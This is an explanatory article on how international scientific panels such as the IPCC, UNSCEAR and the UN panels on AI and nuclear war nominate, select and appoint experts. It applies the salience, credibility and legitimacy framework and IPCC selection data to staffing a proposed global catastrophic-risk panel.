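# Choosing Experts for a Global Catastrophic-Risk Panel: Academies, State Delegations and Government Nomination

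## How does an international scientific panel get its experts?

An international scientific panel is a group of experts that governments or an international organisation convene to report on what research has found about a matter of public concern. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1988. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) dates from 1955. The General Assembly created a panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024 and a panel on artificial intelligence in August 2025.

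Such panels mainly produce assessments, which are structured expert judgements of existing research, made to inform decisions. The members usually run no experiments. They read, weigh the evidence, argue over how sure they can be, and write a report. The United Nations describes the AI panel's work as "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the IPCC's authors also work mostly from published literature. People fight over the membership because an assessment depends on its members' judgement in a way that a repeatable experiment does not, and other people might have weighed the same papers differently.

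A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to damage human civilisation worldwide, including human extinction. Definitions differ on how severe the harm must be. A 2016 HuffPost article included events that might kill a tenth of the world's population, while *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) includes only risks that could make civilisation collapse everywhere or end the species. The Black Death meets only the first definition. It killed about 13 per cent of humanity according to *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, a longer online version of the proposal, and perhaps one person in six according to HuffPost, but civilisation did not collapse worldwide. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3 per cent, meets neither definition. The only past event that the proposal treats as a possible case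 is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, which by some estimates left only a few thousand people alive. Experts on these risks therefore have almost no past cases to learn from and must reason from models and smaller disasters.

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023), a survey by the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, has chapters on nuclear war, biological and chemical weapons, pandemics, AI, near-Earth asteroids, climate catastrophe, supervolcanic eruptions and ecological collapse, among others. A cross-hazard panel is a proposed scientific body that would assess several of these risks together, but none exists yet. Bressler and Alstott want one partly so that policymakers can compare the risks on the same terms. Without one, a finance ministry dividing money between vaccine stocks and asteroid telescopes has to rely on reports from separate groups of experts who use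 different scales.

Their other reason is that the risks interact. *Towards an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2017) describes a project to study all the risks together, partly on the same grounds. Nuclear war is the standard example. In one model included in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), an exchange of 4,000 weapons would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the air and cool the planet by 8 degrees for four to five years. Most of the people who survived the war itself would then probably starve. No weapons scientist can assess the whole of this danger, because it extends to harvests.

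Separate panels also leave gaps between their remits. The UN's AI panel is limited to non-military matters. The nuclear panel's task, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, is to examine what a nuclear war would do, which leaves out what might start one. So neither panel covers whether AI in a military command centre makes a launch more likely.

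### Four steps that debates run together

Picking experts for a panel involves several acts, which different people may perform. Nomination is putting a person's name forward, selection is choosing among the nominees, and appointment is formally making a selected person a member or author. Approval comes later, when governments accept the finished report or its summary by vote or consensus. It matters here because a government that had no say in choosing the authors can still influence the report's wording.

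A hypothetical cross-hazard panel needs an expert for its chapter on supervolcanoes. An invented candidate, Lucía Paredes, is a volcanologist in Ecuador who works out how ash and sulphur from a very large eruption would cut food production.

- **Nomination.** The official who draws up Ecuador's list works in the environment ministry, asks the climate scientists she knows, and never hears of Paredes. An international union of volcanologists sends in the name instead.
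- **Selection.** A committee of scientists has thirty names for two places. It takes Paredes, partly for her work on crops and partly because nearly all the others come from Europe and North America.
- **Appointment.** The UN General Assembly votes on the full list of members. One state dislikes the whole idea of the panel and votes no. The list passes.
- **Approval.** Three years later government delegates go through the summary line by line. One delegation will not accept a sentence on how few countries hold enough grain, and Paredes has to soften it before the meeting can move on.

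A different actor controlled each of the four steps, and each could have kept either Paredes or her finding out of the report. Reforming one step would not have changed the other three. If Ecuador's ministry had searched more widely, Paredes would have reached the list sooner, but her sentence about grain would still have been cut.

The UN's AI panel went through the first three steps of the same sequence. A public call for nominations, open to anyone, ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office then reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40 people, giving some weight to nominations from member states. On 12 February 2026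 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a report from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. The United States, which had asked for the vote, objected to the panel itself. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, whom Russia had nominated. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against one name, and it abstained. There is no fourth step, since the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

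Control over one step can also give influence over another. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments are among those who nominate authors, and the Bureau, the elected group of scientists that leads the IPCC's work, selects them. But governments elect the Bureau, so people who sometimes complain that governments choose the authors are partly right, as are those who reply that scientists do. In March 2023, the IPCC (2023) wrote to governments about nominations for a new Bureau, which they were to elect in Nairobi that July. Governments also control the last step for part of the text. They approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the long chapters behind it need only their general acceptance.

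### Four models

Panels combine the steps in four main ways.

The IPCC uses *government nomination*, in which governments nominate experts and a scientific bureau selects from among them. Each government submits its names through its focal point, the office that handles IPCC business. Observer organisations, which the IPCC admits as non-voting participants, may also nominate experts.

Under *state delegation*, member states hold the seats and each sends a delegation of scientists. UNSCEAR has 31 such states, according to the UN's internal auditors at OIOS (2026). A state's delegation can include foreigners. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2010) mentions Dutch scientists in the Belgian delegation.

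In *academy nomination*, national academies or scientific unions name or choose the experts. The US National Academies do this at the national level. According to the *Review of Institute of Medicine and National Research Council Recommendations*, their committees typically have 10 to 15 members, all independent of the agency that sponsors the study, and the public can comment on the names.

In *direct appointment*, a chair or an official chooses the members. At the World Health Organization, the Director-General selects expert committee members from standing lists of advisers, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. The UN Secretary-General appointed the 21 members of the nuclear war panel after receiving names from member states and through a public call.

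| Model | Nomination | Selection | Appointment | Approval of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government nomination (IPCC) | Governments, observer organisations, Bureau members | Bureau | Bureau; no separate vote on names | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| State delegation (UNSCEAR) | Each member state | Each member state | Each member state | The delegations, sitting as the committee |
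| Academy nomination (US National Academies) | Academies or scientific unions | The academy | The academy | The academy; governments have no vote |
| Direct appointment (UN panels on AI and nuclear war) | Member states, open call | The Secretary-General, with staff | The Secretary-General, or the General Assembly on his proposal | None by governments for the AI panel |

In practice, the models overlap and vary more than the table shows. Academies can play a part in a panel that uses another model. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of academies, has a guide called *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*, which directs scientists to two routes onto the IPCC's lists, through their own government or through an observer organisation. Government nomination also varies. Focal points submit a list that their government has approved, but how they compile it differs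 from country to country, as the book chapter *Order of Scientific Assessment* notes.

Still, the methods in the table differ in who controls selection. Under state delegation, member states control almost everything. In the IPCC's model, governments have a large part in the first step and full control of the last, while scientists control the steps in between. Under direct appointment, one office controls the middle of the process. The best choice depends on how much one values independence, expertise, speed and political uptake (the use of a panel's findings in negotiations, laws, standards or budgets).

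### Why a cross-hazard panel is harder to staff

All four models developed around panels with a single subject, which makes it easier for members to judge expertise outside their own specialty. About 180 scientists from 30 member states and 10 international organisations attended UNSCEAR's 2024 session (UN Information Service, 2024), and they had radiation as a shared subject. A radiation biologist and a radiation physicist have different training, but each has a fair idea of who is good at the other's job.

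Even one catastrophic hazard can require experts from many fields. The nuclear war panel has 21 members to cover seven areas, from radiation studies and atmospheric science to agriculture, public health and economics, which comes to three people per area. Covering eight hazards in the same depth would take 168 people if nobody worked on more than one. The true number would be lower, since an atmospheric scientist can use much the same tools to study smoke from burning cities and ash from volcanoes. But a panel of manageable size would still have perhaps one or two people for many of its subjects, and selectors would mostly be judging candidates from unfamiliar fields. A virologist, for example, would find it hard to tell whether a famous AI researcher is also a first-rate one.

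Nominators also have trouble knowing where to look. The longer version of Bressler and Alstott's proposal gives eleven examples of fields with relevant research, including geology, statistics, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Most of this research is part of each field's ordinary work and isn't labelled as catastrophic-risk research. Someone who models wheat yields in cold summers may know something crucial about nuclear winter but never have thought of applying to a panel on catastrophes. Existing nomination systems would not find her either. Britain's IPCC focal point is in the climate science team of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Contributing to the IPCC*. That team is well placed to find climate scientists, but not people who study engineered viruses.

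The supply of specialists also varies widely between hazards. The AI panel had about 65 applicants for every seat. Nobody has run such a call for supervolcanoes, but the pool is surely much smaller. In a single open call for all hazards, AI researchers would probably crowd out volcanologists unless the panel reserved places for each subject. Conflicts of interest can also be harder to avoid in small fields. For its 2020 report, the Global Challenges Foundation drew on NASA's planetary defence officer, a member of the UN's office for outer space and a scientist with a post at the European Space Agency. They are obvious people to ask about asteroids, but they work for the bodies that run the programmes a panel would have to judge. It may be hard to find replacements who know as much and have no such tie.

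Some of the knowledge a panel needs is unpublished. The risk of an accidental nuclear war depends largely on the systems that launch the missiles, as the Foundation's 2020 report points out, and hundreds of weapons are ready to launch within minutes of an order. A panel would especially want to know how those systems would handle a false alarm or a cyberattack, but nuclear states guard that information closely. An engineer who has worked on a launch system may know the answer but be unable to publish it, while an academic has to work from old files and accidents that became public. Much of the equivalent knowledge about AI is held by companies, which test their own models before release and decide how much of the results to share.

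## What makes one way of choosing experts better than another?

Governments set up scientific panels to get reports they can use, but they don't always use them. In the mid-1990s, some of the world's most renowned biodiversity scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment, mainly for the member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The scientists worked independently of the treaty's politics and put the text through careful peer review (Cash and Clark 2001, *From science to policy*). The member states largely ignored it. They had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen to answer, according to *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues 2002).

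A panel can therefore have excellent, independent members and still fail. Cash and colleagues explain such failures with three attributes of information. Information is *salient* if it bears on a decision its user faces and arrives in time. A farmer choosing a planting date needs to know when the rains will start, and a forecast of the season's total rainfall won't help much. Information is *credible* if the user believes it is scientifically sound. It is *legitimate* if the user believes that the people who produced it followed a fair process and took the user's concerns into account. An assessment needs enough of all three for several audiences at once, and a serious shortage of any one can make it fail.

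The choice of experts matters because most ministers can't check a climate model. They judge the science by whether recognised experts took part and whether the organisation has been right before, and they judge fairness partly by who took part. The list of members is evidence on both before the panel has written anything. In the IPCC's early years, for example, participants from developing countries complained about how few of the scientists came from countries like theirs.

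### Where the framework comes from

The usual citation is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which Cash, Clark and six others published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that efforts to use science are more likely to succeed when someone manages the boundary between researchers and decision-makers in a way that raises all three attributes together. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the paper drew on more than 30 case studies. The 2002 paper, by much the same team, describes four areas of research: groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and fish stocks in the North Atlantic.

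The clearest comparison comes from groundwater management. In southwest Nebraska, the manager of a local water district and a county agricultural adviser brought farmers together with federal geologists and university economists to build a model of the aquifer. Farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. The scientists kept control of the modelling and had their peers review it. By the late 1990s, several districts in Texas were ready to restrict pumping, but they had no close ties to scientists, and their managers lacked the evidence to persuade local people that restrictions were worthwhile.

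Much of the thinking came out of the Global Environmental Assessment project, in which an international group of researchers spent several years comparing assessments. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash 2006) describes their method. The group started from cases, without a fixed theory, but expected the content of the reports and the ties between the people writing and using them to explain most of the differences in influence. After a first round, they decided that the process of making a report mattered more than its text, and that credibility was only one of three conditions. The case authors then re-examined their cases for all three. The book's nine case studies range from climate assessments in the 1970s to farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom planted according to El Niño forecasts.

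This is a reasonable way to find an idea but a weak way to confirm it. Researchers who return to their own cases looking for three attributes will probably find them, and Clark and colleagues say they set out to explore propositions "rather than test hypotheses". They also treat the attributes as necessary but not sufficient for influence. None of the four areas in the 2002 paper isolates the choice of experts. Nebraska, for example, had a mixed group of participants, but it also had local data, two go-betweens and contacts going back to the 1970s. The framework is useful for working out what to ask about a nomination system, but it can't predict how many more governments would act on a report if the system changed.

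### When one attribute costs another

Raising one attribute can lower another. Clark and colleagues describe a tension in selecting members between choosing the "best" scientists and choosing people who may know less but whose views the relevant decision-makers trust.

Suppose a committee is choosing two authors for a chapter on supervolcanoes. It reserves one place for an African scientist because no other chapter has an African author, but none of its thirty candidates is African. The committee reopens the call for three months and appoints a Kenyan geologist with a strong record on earthquakes but no publications on very large eruptions. African governments now have more reason to regard the report as partly theirs. But the chapter starts three months late, and volcanologists who see the author list may wonder why a specialist in eruptions was not chosen.

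In this example, the delay is certain, but the loss of credibility depends on the person chosen. The geologist might know of ash deposits in the Rift Valley that no other candidate had used, and the choice would then improve the science too. Cash and colleagues note that wider participation can "taint" science with politics in some people's eyes but can also bring in knowledge that the panel was missing.

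In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) looked for such trade-offs in practice. ("Relevance" is their word for salience.) They held two workshops of 11 people each and interviewed eight more, all scientists or policymakers with long experience of biodiversity panels and similar bodies. One policymaker complained that "we cannot wait for three years" for peer-reviewed papers. Other participants recalled that inadequate checking had let the IPCC's 2007 report include an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which opponents used to attack the panel's peer review.

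Sarkki and colleagues think people can ease most of these tensions, often by planning ahead or spending more. The volcano committee could have started looking for African candidates before the first call closed, though this would have taken some staff time. A harder problem is that universities reward scientists for publishing papers but seldom for panel work. One interviewee described volunteers on the two-year UK National Ecosystem Assessment who could not keep up the effort after 13 months. Those who stay to the end probably have secure posts and patient employers, whichever body nominated them.

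### Criticisms of the framework

All three attributes are perceptions, and Cash and colleagues acknowledge that these differ between audiences. In their example, state officials trust a survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists did it and their peers reviewed it, while local landowners distrust it because those geologists don't know local conditions. A panel therefore has no single level of credibility. On a cross-hazard panel, a retired weapons designer might reassure a nuclear-armed state but put off states without nuclear weapons.

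The attributes also overlap. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the concepts "hazy" and note that people use them to mean different things. The cod fishery off Newfoundland is an example of the overlap. Before the stock collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from offshore boats and had no way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen, who objected. Cash and colleagues class their complaint as mainly one of legitimacy, because the process had left out the fishermen's observations. But it was also a complaint about bad data, and the collapse suggests that the fishermen were right. Anyone scoring that assessment would have to put the complaint under one heading or count it twice.

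Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are hard to measure because they are vague. Sarkki and colleagues tried to make them easier to observe by breaking them down into features of a panel. They began with 44 features and cut them to 14, including independence, quality checks and timely outputs. Even these are broad. "Independence" covers freedom from outside control, neutrality and the range of the membership, and a panel could do well on one of these and badly on another. Two years later, Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, proposed iterativity as a further attribute to reflect how relations between scientists and policymakers change over time. They may well be right about those changes, but iterativity would also have to be measured.

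Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, raise a more basic objection, that the three attributes mostly reflect scientists' views. From more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector, they drew a different list: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Three of the four could count as parts of salience (relevance), and neither fairness nor scientific soundness is listed separately. This is a useful warning to panel designers who focus only on membership. But urban water managers seldom need rival states to accept a finding. Legitimacy probably matters more in a UN negotiation, where a delegation can reject a report because its country had no part in it.

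Cash and Belloy (2020) reply cautiously for the original side in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*. They consider four pressures on the framework: links between local and global decisions, demands for equity, digital technology and "post-truth" politics. They tentatively conclude that it remains useful. In published comments, one peer reviewer warned that readers could see the paper as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework" and noted that it offered testable hypotheses without explaining how to test them. Cash and Belloy responded by acknowledging some of the critics and suggesting comparative case studies. The same reviewer credited the three attributes with "immense practical utility". Organisations do use them, although wide use is not much of a test. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES has adopted them, and *Scientific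 Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies a version to the design of health committees.

### Four criteria that are easier to observe

Independence, expertise, speed and political uptake are narrower criteria than salience, credibility and legitimacy, and easier to check. A selection method can directly change independence, expertise and speed. Political uptake should result from salience, credibility and legitimacy, so a panel might do well on the other three criteria and still score badly on uptake.

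| Criterion | Link to the framework | What an observer can count |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Credibility and legitimacy | Share of members whom a government employs |
| Expertise | Credibility | Share of the panel's subjects on which at least two members have published peer-reviewed research in the past ten years |
| Speed | Salience | Months from the panel's mandate to its first report |
| Political uptake | The intended result of all three attributes | Laws, standards, budgets and negotiating texts that cite the panel within five years |

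All of these counts leave something out. The share of government employees, for example, leaves out looser ties to government. It treats a professor whose laboratory depends on ministry grants as independent, but not a scientist with a protected post at a national weather service, even if she can speak more freely. The share also varies a lot on small panels. On the 21-member nuclear war panel, one member joining or leaving government employment would change it by nearly five percentage points. A low share isn't always a good sign for political uptake either, since the Global Biodiversity Assessment gained little from keeping its distance from governments.

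Counting publications misses people whose best work is secret, such as missile engineers. The result also depends on who drew up the list of subjects. According to *Whose Views?*, an article from the Canadian research centre CIPS, economists and engineers dominate the IPCC's authors, while sociologists, human geographers and political scientists are marginal. If the list includes the cost of cutting emissions but not why households use more energy, a team of economists could get the highest possible score.

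In judging speed, whether the report arrives while the decision is still open matters more than how many months it takes. A report that takes 14 months and misses a treaty conference by a week is less useful than one that takes 20 months and arrives before the next conference. Sarkki and colleagues note that advice can also come too early, since policymakers may have forgotten it by the time they turn to the issue. It would also help to measure the time spent selecting experts separately from the time spent writing. The UN's AI panel took about half a year from its creation to get its members.

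Political uptake is the hardest to count well. A government may cite a report because it changed the government's mind, or because it supports a decision already made. McKenzie, Posner and Tillmann (2014) call the second kind of use strategic, and a tally of citations doesn't distinguish it from the first. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) examined 22 cases of land and water management in Europe and Latin America, and the research did not serve as an impartial arbiter between policy options in any of them. A tally, such as a five-year count of laws and budgets, also misses slow or indirect influence. For example, one of Sarkki and colleagues' interviewees thought that the Global Biodiversity Assessment had taught the organisers of later biodiversity panels how to do better, partly by getting a mandate from governments first.

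None of the four counts directly measures whether the people affected by a report had a fair part in it. The nearest simple figure is the share of members from each region. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that in several recent IPCC reports, 42 per cent of authors came from Europe and 19 per cent from North America and the Caribbean. Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, though more than three-quarters of the world's people live there. Such figures are worth collecting for any panel, but an author who led a chapter counts the same in them as one who came to a single meeting.

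## How does government nomination work in the IPCC?

In 2025 the IPCC recruited authors for its Seventh Assessment Report, and it has published enough about the process to show how a candidate moves through it. Three Working Groups each write one volume. The first covers the physical science of climate, the second covers the harm climate change does and how people can adapt, and the third covers cutting emissions. Every chapter has coordinating lead authors who run it, lead authors who write it, and review editors who help the authors deal with reviewers' comments.

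Ruth Chebet is an invented candidate who studies drought and maize at a Kenyan university. She has never worked on an IPCC report and wants to be a lead author in the second volume.

### From the call to the author list

Chebet's chances depended partly on decisions made before anyone asked for names. In December 2024 scientists met in Kuala Lumpur to draft the chapter outlines, and in February 2025 governments agreed the final versions in Hangzhou. The IPCC needs authors only for topics in the outline, so Chebet would have had nothing to apply for if governments had removed food production.

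On 7 March the IPCC (2025) wrote to each government's focal point, or to the foreign ministry if the country had none, and asked for names by 17 April. Observer organisations and members of the Bureau got similar letters. Chebet can't apply herself, so she needs her government, an observer organisation or a Bureau member to nominate her. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) recommended that scientists go through their focal point but said they could also approach an observer organisation. Kenya's focal point closed its list on 14 April, three days before the IPCC's deadline. Chebet sends a form naming the chapter and role she wants, a list of publications and a CV of at most four pages, in English.

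The work is unpaid. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a coordinating lead author should expect to spend two and a half to three months on it over three years, in addition to attending four week-long meetings. The IPCC expects whoever nominated an author to pay for travel, and keeps a trust fund for authors from poorer countries whose governments can't. When the IPCC (2025) announced the results to governments in August 2025, it warned that it could not guarantee this support, so Chebet could win a place and then have trouble getting to the meetings.

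The Working Group Bureau, the part of the Bureau that leads one volume, chooses among the nominees. Working Group II's has two co-chairs and eight vice-chairs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). The IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) describes how they chose from 1,541 nominations. Each of the ten members first picked 60 people, which makes at most 600 different names, so at least 941 nominations were not picked in this round. The co-chairs then proposed coordinating lead authors and, after comments from the other members, whole chapter teams. They went back to the full list when a field or region was missing. Suppose the first proposed team for the food chapter has four Europeans and nobody from East Africa. A vice-chair points this out, somebody remembers Chebet's CV, and she is added to the team.

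The other two groups worked a little differently. In Working Group I, nine people had three weeks for their first pass through 1,019 nominations, which could mean some 4,000 pages of CVs. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) shows that they divided the work, with vice-chairs concentrating on particular chapters and co-chairs on particular regions. In Working Group III, members ranked the nominees separately for almost six weeks before they met to compare rankings, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). Ranking separately probably gives a quiet vice-chair more influence than commenting on a draft by the co-chairs does.

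All three groups finished their selections in Geneva at the start of July and presented them to the full Bureau on 2 July. The IPCC then invited the people chosen. It also checked them for conflicts of interest.

The written procedure (Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work) gives the selectors four aims for each author team:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
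- geographical representation, with at least one and normally two or more people from developing countries;
- a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience;
- gender balance.

The procedure doesn't weight these aims. It lets a Working Group Bureau choose people whom nobody nominated, if it knows them "through their publications and works". Afterwards the selectors must report to governments on how far they met the aims, but governments don't vote on the names.

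It isn't entirely clear who makes the final selection. Appendix A gives this role to the Working Group Bureaux, while the full Bureau's terms of reference can be read as giving it to the Bureau collectively. In a review of its procedures, the IPCC (2026) recorded its chair's view that there was "genuine confusion" about this. The difference could matter in a dispute, since the ten people on the Working Group Bureau leading a volume might pick a different team than the full Bureau of more than thirty would. Governments could have settled the question in Bangkok in March 2026, but they postponed the review to future sessions.

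### Who got through

In August 2025 the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors, 17.6 per cent of the 3,771 people nominated. They come from 111 countries. Developing countries and economies in transition (mostly formerly communist states) supplied 51 per cent, up from 44 per cent in the Sixth Assessment, and 46 per cent are women, up from 33 per cent. The Sixth Assessment had 721 authors from just over 90 countries.

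Competition has become stiffer. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet gives about 2,827 nominations for the Sixth Assessment, so roughly one in four succeeded. (The fact sheet counts 743 people chosen, not 721, and notes that author numbers change as people join and resign.) The true odds in 2025 were slightly better than 17.6 per cent, because 3,771 is the sum of the three groups' totals and many people were nominated to more than one group.

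The groups' reports give enough detail to work out how different kinds of nominee fared.

| Nominees, Seventh Assessment | Nominated | Chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,771 | 664 | 17.6% |
| Women | 1,449 | 304 | 21.0% |
| Men | 2,322 | 360 | 15.5% |
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 1,857 | 340 | 18.3% |
| Developed countries | 1,914 | 324 | 16.9% |
| Africa (Working Groups I and II only) | 286 | 66 | 23.1% |
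| Europe (I and II only) | 824 | 122 | 14.8% |
| Asia (I and II only) | 670 | 73 | 10.9% |
| Former IPCC authors or review editors (I and II only) | 434 | 161 | 37.1% |
| Newcomers to those roles (I and II only) | 2,126 | 281 | 13.2% |

The biggest gap is between newcomers and people who had already been an author or review editor, who were nearly three times as likely to get a place in the first two groups. This may be justified, since former authors know the job and some are leaders in their field. But the selectors are also more likely to know them personally, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations. The third group shows no such gap, although it doesn't define "new" and may have counted differently.

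Being African helps Chebet, but less than one might think. For the first volume, African nominations rose from 54 in the Sixth Assessment to 95 in the Seventh, after the IPCC helped run almost twenty regional webinars to attract new people, but the number of Africans chosen fell from 25 to 22. In both groups, Asian nominees were less likely to be chosen than those from any other region. A government or region can't get more places just by sending more names, because the selectors try to balance the whole list.

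People from developing countries made up 49 per cent of nominees and 51 per cent of those chosen, so their overall share depends a good deal on who does the nominating. Selection changed the share of women more, raising it from 38 per cent of nominees to 46 per cent of authors.

These figures all count people by nationality, sex and experience. None of the three groups published a figure for the first aim on the list, the range of views and expertise. Several Bureau members want the criteria defined more clearly. According to the IPCC's review, Cromwel Lukorito, a Kenyan member, suggested sub-criteria to deal with the tension between regional representation and expertise. In the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026), Kenya's government asked for one standard set of criteria across the Working Groups, covering career stage and diversity of expertise as well as geography.

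### What the headcounts miss

Researchers have long found the IPCC's authorship lopsided. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) found that close to half of all countries had never had an IPCC author, and that none of these countries belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. The panel has clearly improved on this measure.

Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced where the third volume of the Fifth Assessment's authors had trained and with whom they had published. British and American institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors wrote together regularly. The researchers doubted that wider geographical participation brings as much variety of opinion as people hope. For example, an Indian and a Brazilian economist who took their doctorates in the same American department count as two developing-country authors but may well build the same sort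 of model.

The latest author list gives some support to this worry. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half of the new authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42 per cent work at institutions there. That share is still a record for an assessment report. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries. Scientists had told Tandon's outlet, Carbon Brief, that people from the global south often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north.

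Counting by workplace also has problems. It counts a Kenyan who moved to London last year under the UK, though they still know how drought affects Kenyan farms. On either measure, authors cluster in relatively few places. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has 13 authors, Imperial College London has 11 and the University of Cape Town has 10.

Balancing authors geographically, whether by citizenship or workplace, can leave in place the imbalance between economists and sociologists that CIPS described, since a chapter can draw its economists from every continent. The outline probably has more effect on the mix of disciplines. Working Group II's Bureau drew up a list of areas of expertise to match the agreed chapters, and Working Groups I and III matched nominees to keywords that their Bureaux had agreed in advance. A discipline missing from the keywords will be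 easy to overlook, however many of its members are nominated.

### Who opens the door

The IPCC (2024) published a list of participants in the December 2024 scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur, along with everyone who nominated them. The list includes 207 experts and 34 Bureau members.

| Source of nomination | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments only | 137 | 66% |
| Observer organisations only | 30 | 14% |
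| Government and observer organisation | 17 | 8% |
| Government and Bureau, in five cases with an observer organisation too | 12 | 6% |
| Bureau only | 11 | 5% |

Four in five therefore had government backing, and 41 people did not. Participants only drafted outlines at the five-day meeting, so the mix among the report's authors may be different. The list also leaves out unsuccessful nominees, so it can't show which route gives the best odds. Future Earth, an international research network and IPCC observer organisation, has published that five of the 27 people it nominated as authors got places. That is about the same success rate as for nominees in general, although 27 is a small sample.

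The nominating government need not be the candidate's own. Two Mexican scientists attended without a nomination from Mexico; Guatemala nominated one and the Bureau the other. Guatemala also nominated a Bolivian who works in Bolivia. Only the Bureau nominated the two Congolese experts, who work at the same university. The list doesn't show whether Mexico and Congo turned these people down or never submitted their names, but either way a candidate could bypass an unhelpful focal point.

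In Appendix A of its procedures, the IPCC asks governments to "identify appropriate experts" but lets them choose the method. Britain's energy department published an open call, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), which gave applicants until 10 April, a week before the IPCC's deadline. In it, the department set out the IPCC's criteria and encouraged women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, among others, to apply, but didn't explain how it would choose between applicants or whether it would turn anyone down.

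Accounts differ on what focal points do with applications. Tandon says they assess the applications and forward a subset. The InterAcademy Partnership, answering a scientist who had heard nothing back, thought that a focal point would "probably submit" whatever it received. Both could be right, for different countries. Governments control this stage completely, and it is the least visible part of the process. The IPCC's totals count only the names it receives, so they don't show how many applicants the focal points held back.

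### Does nomination amount to control?

Governments can influence the author list in several ways besides nominating candidates. They agree on the reports' outlines and elect the Bureau, and *New assessment cycle*, a scholarly chapter on how IPCC reports begin, describes how they influence that election. Under Appendix A, the Working Group Bureaux select authors subject to governments' "general guidance and review", and Bureau members may bring a representative of their government to Bureau sessions. A government can also make it hard for an author to take part by declining to pay for their travel.

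Saudi Arabia seems to have used the nomination system more thoroughly than most countries. Only five people on the Kuala Lumpur list were each nominated by a government, an observer organisation and the Bureau, and four of them work at Saudi institutions. One is at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and two are at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center, an IPCC observer organisation that nominated both of them. The centre has five authors in the Seventh Assessment. Tandon found 13 authors at Saudi institutions in total, of whom only five are Saudi citizens.

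The case shows that observer-organisation status is a poor proxy for independence from governments. However, the thirteen people are only 2 per cent of the authors, they may well be good, and nobody has shown that the extra nominations helped them. Other organisations also nominated their own staff, as Imperial College London did with two climate scientists.

The charge that governments control the process is much weaker for the choice between nominees. More than four in five nominations fail. No government can veto another country's candidate or force its own onto a chapter, and the Bureau may look beyond the lists if they are poor. A government also cannot easily keep its own scientists out. The usual federal process for nominating Americans broke down in 2025, yet 55 of the new authors work in the United States, more than in any other country except Britain.

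IPBES, the biodiversity panel, selects experts in much the same way as the IPCC but gives governments more control. Governments and other organisations nominate candidates, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel chooses among them. Unlike the IPCC, IPBES limits people nominated by organisations other than governments to 20 per cent of those selected.

An IPBES-style cap of 20 per cent on experts nominated only by observer organisations might make little difference in an ordinary year. It would have excluded nobody on the Kuala Lumpur list, where such experts made up 14 per cent. It would start to matter if several large countries stopped nominating at the same time and their scientists all had to come in through universities and scientific unions. The panel would then have to turn away good candidates when it most needed another route to them. The argument for a cap is that governments may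 take more notice of a report whose authors they nominated. A panel that wanted this benefit could instead reserve a minimum share for government nominees and let the selectors waive it when governments nominated too few suitable people.

The IPCC's model protects the choice of individual authors from government influence fairly well, but it protects the earlier steps less well. A minister who wanted to influence the report would gain little by pressing for one favoured professor among 664 authors, and more by backing a friendly candidate for the Bureau or arguing over a chapter outline. The most important safeguard is probably that there are several routes to nomination, which limits the damage any one focal point can do by ignoring people.

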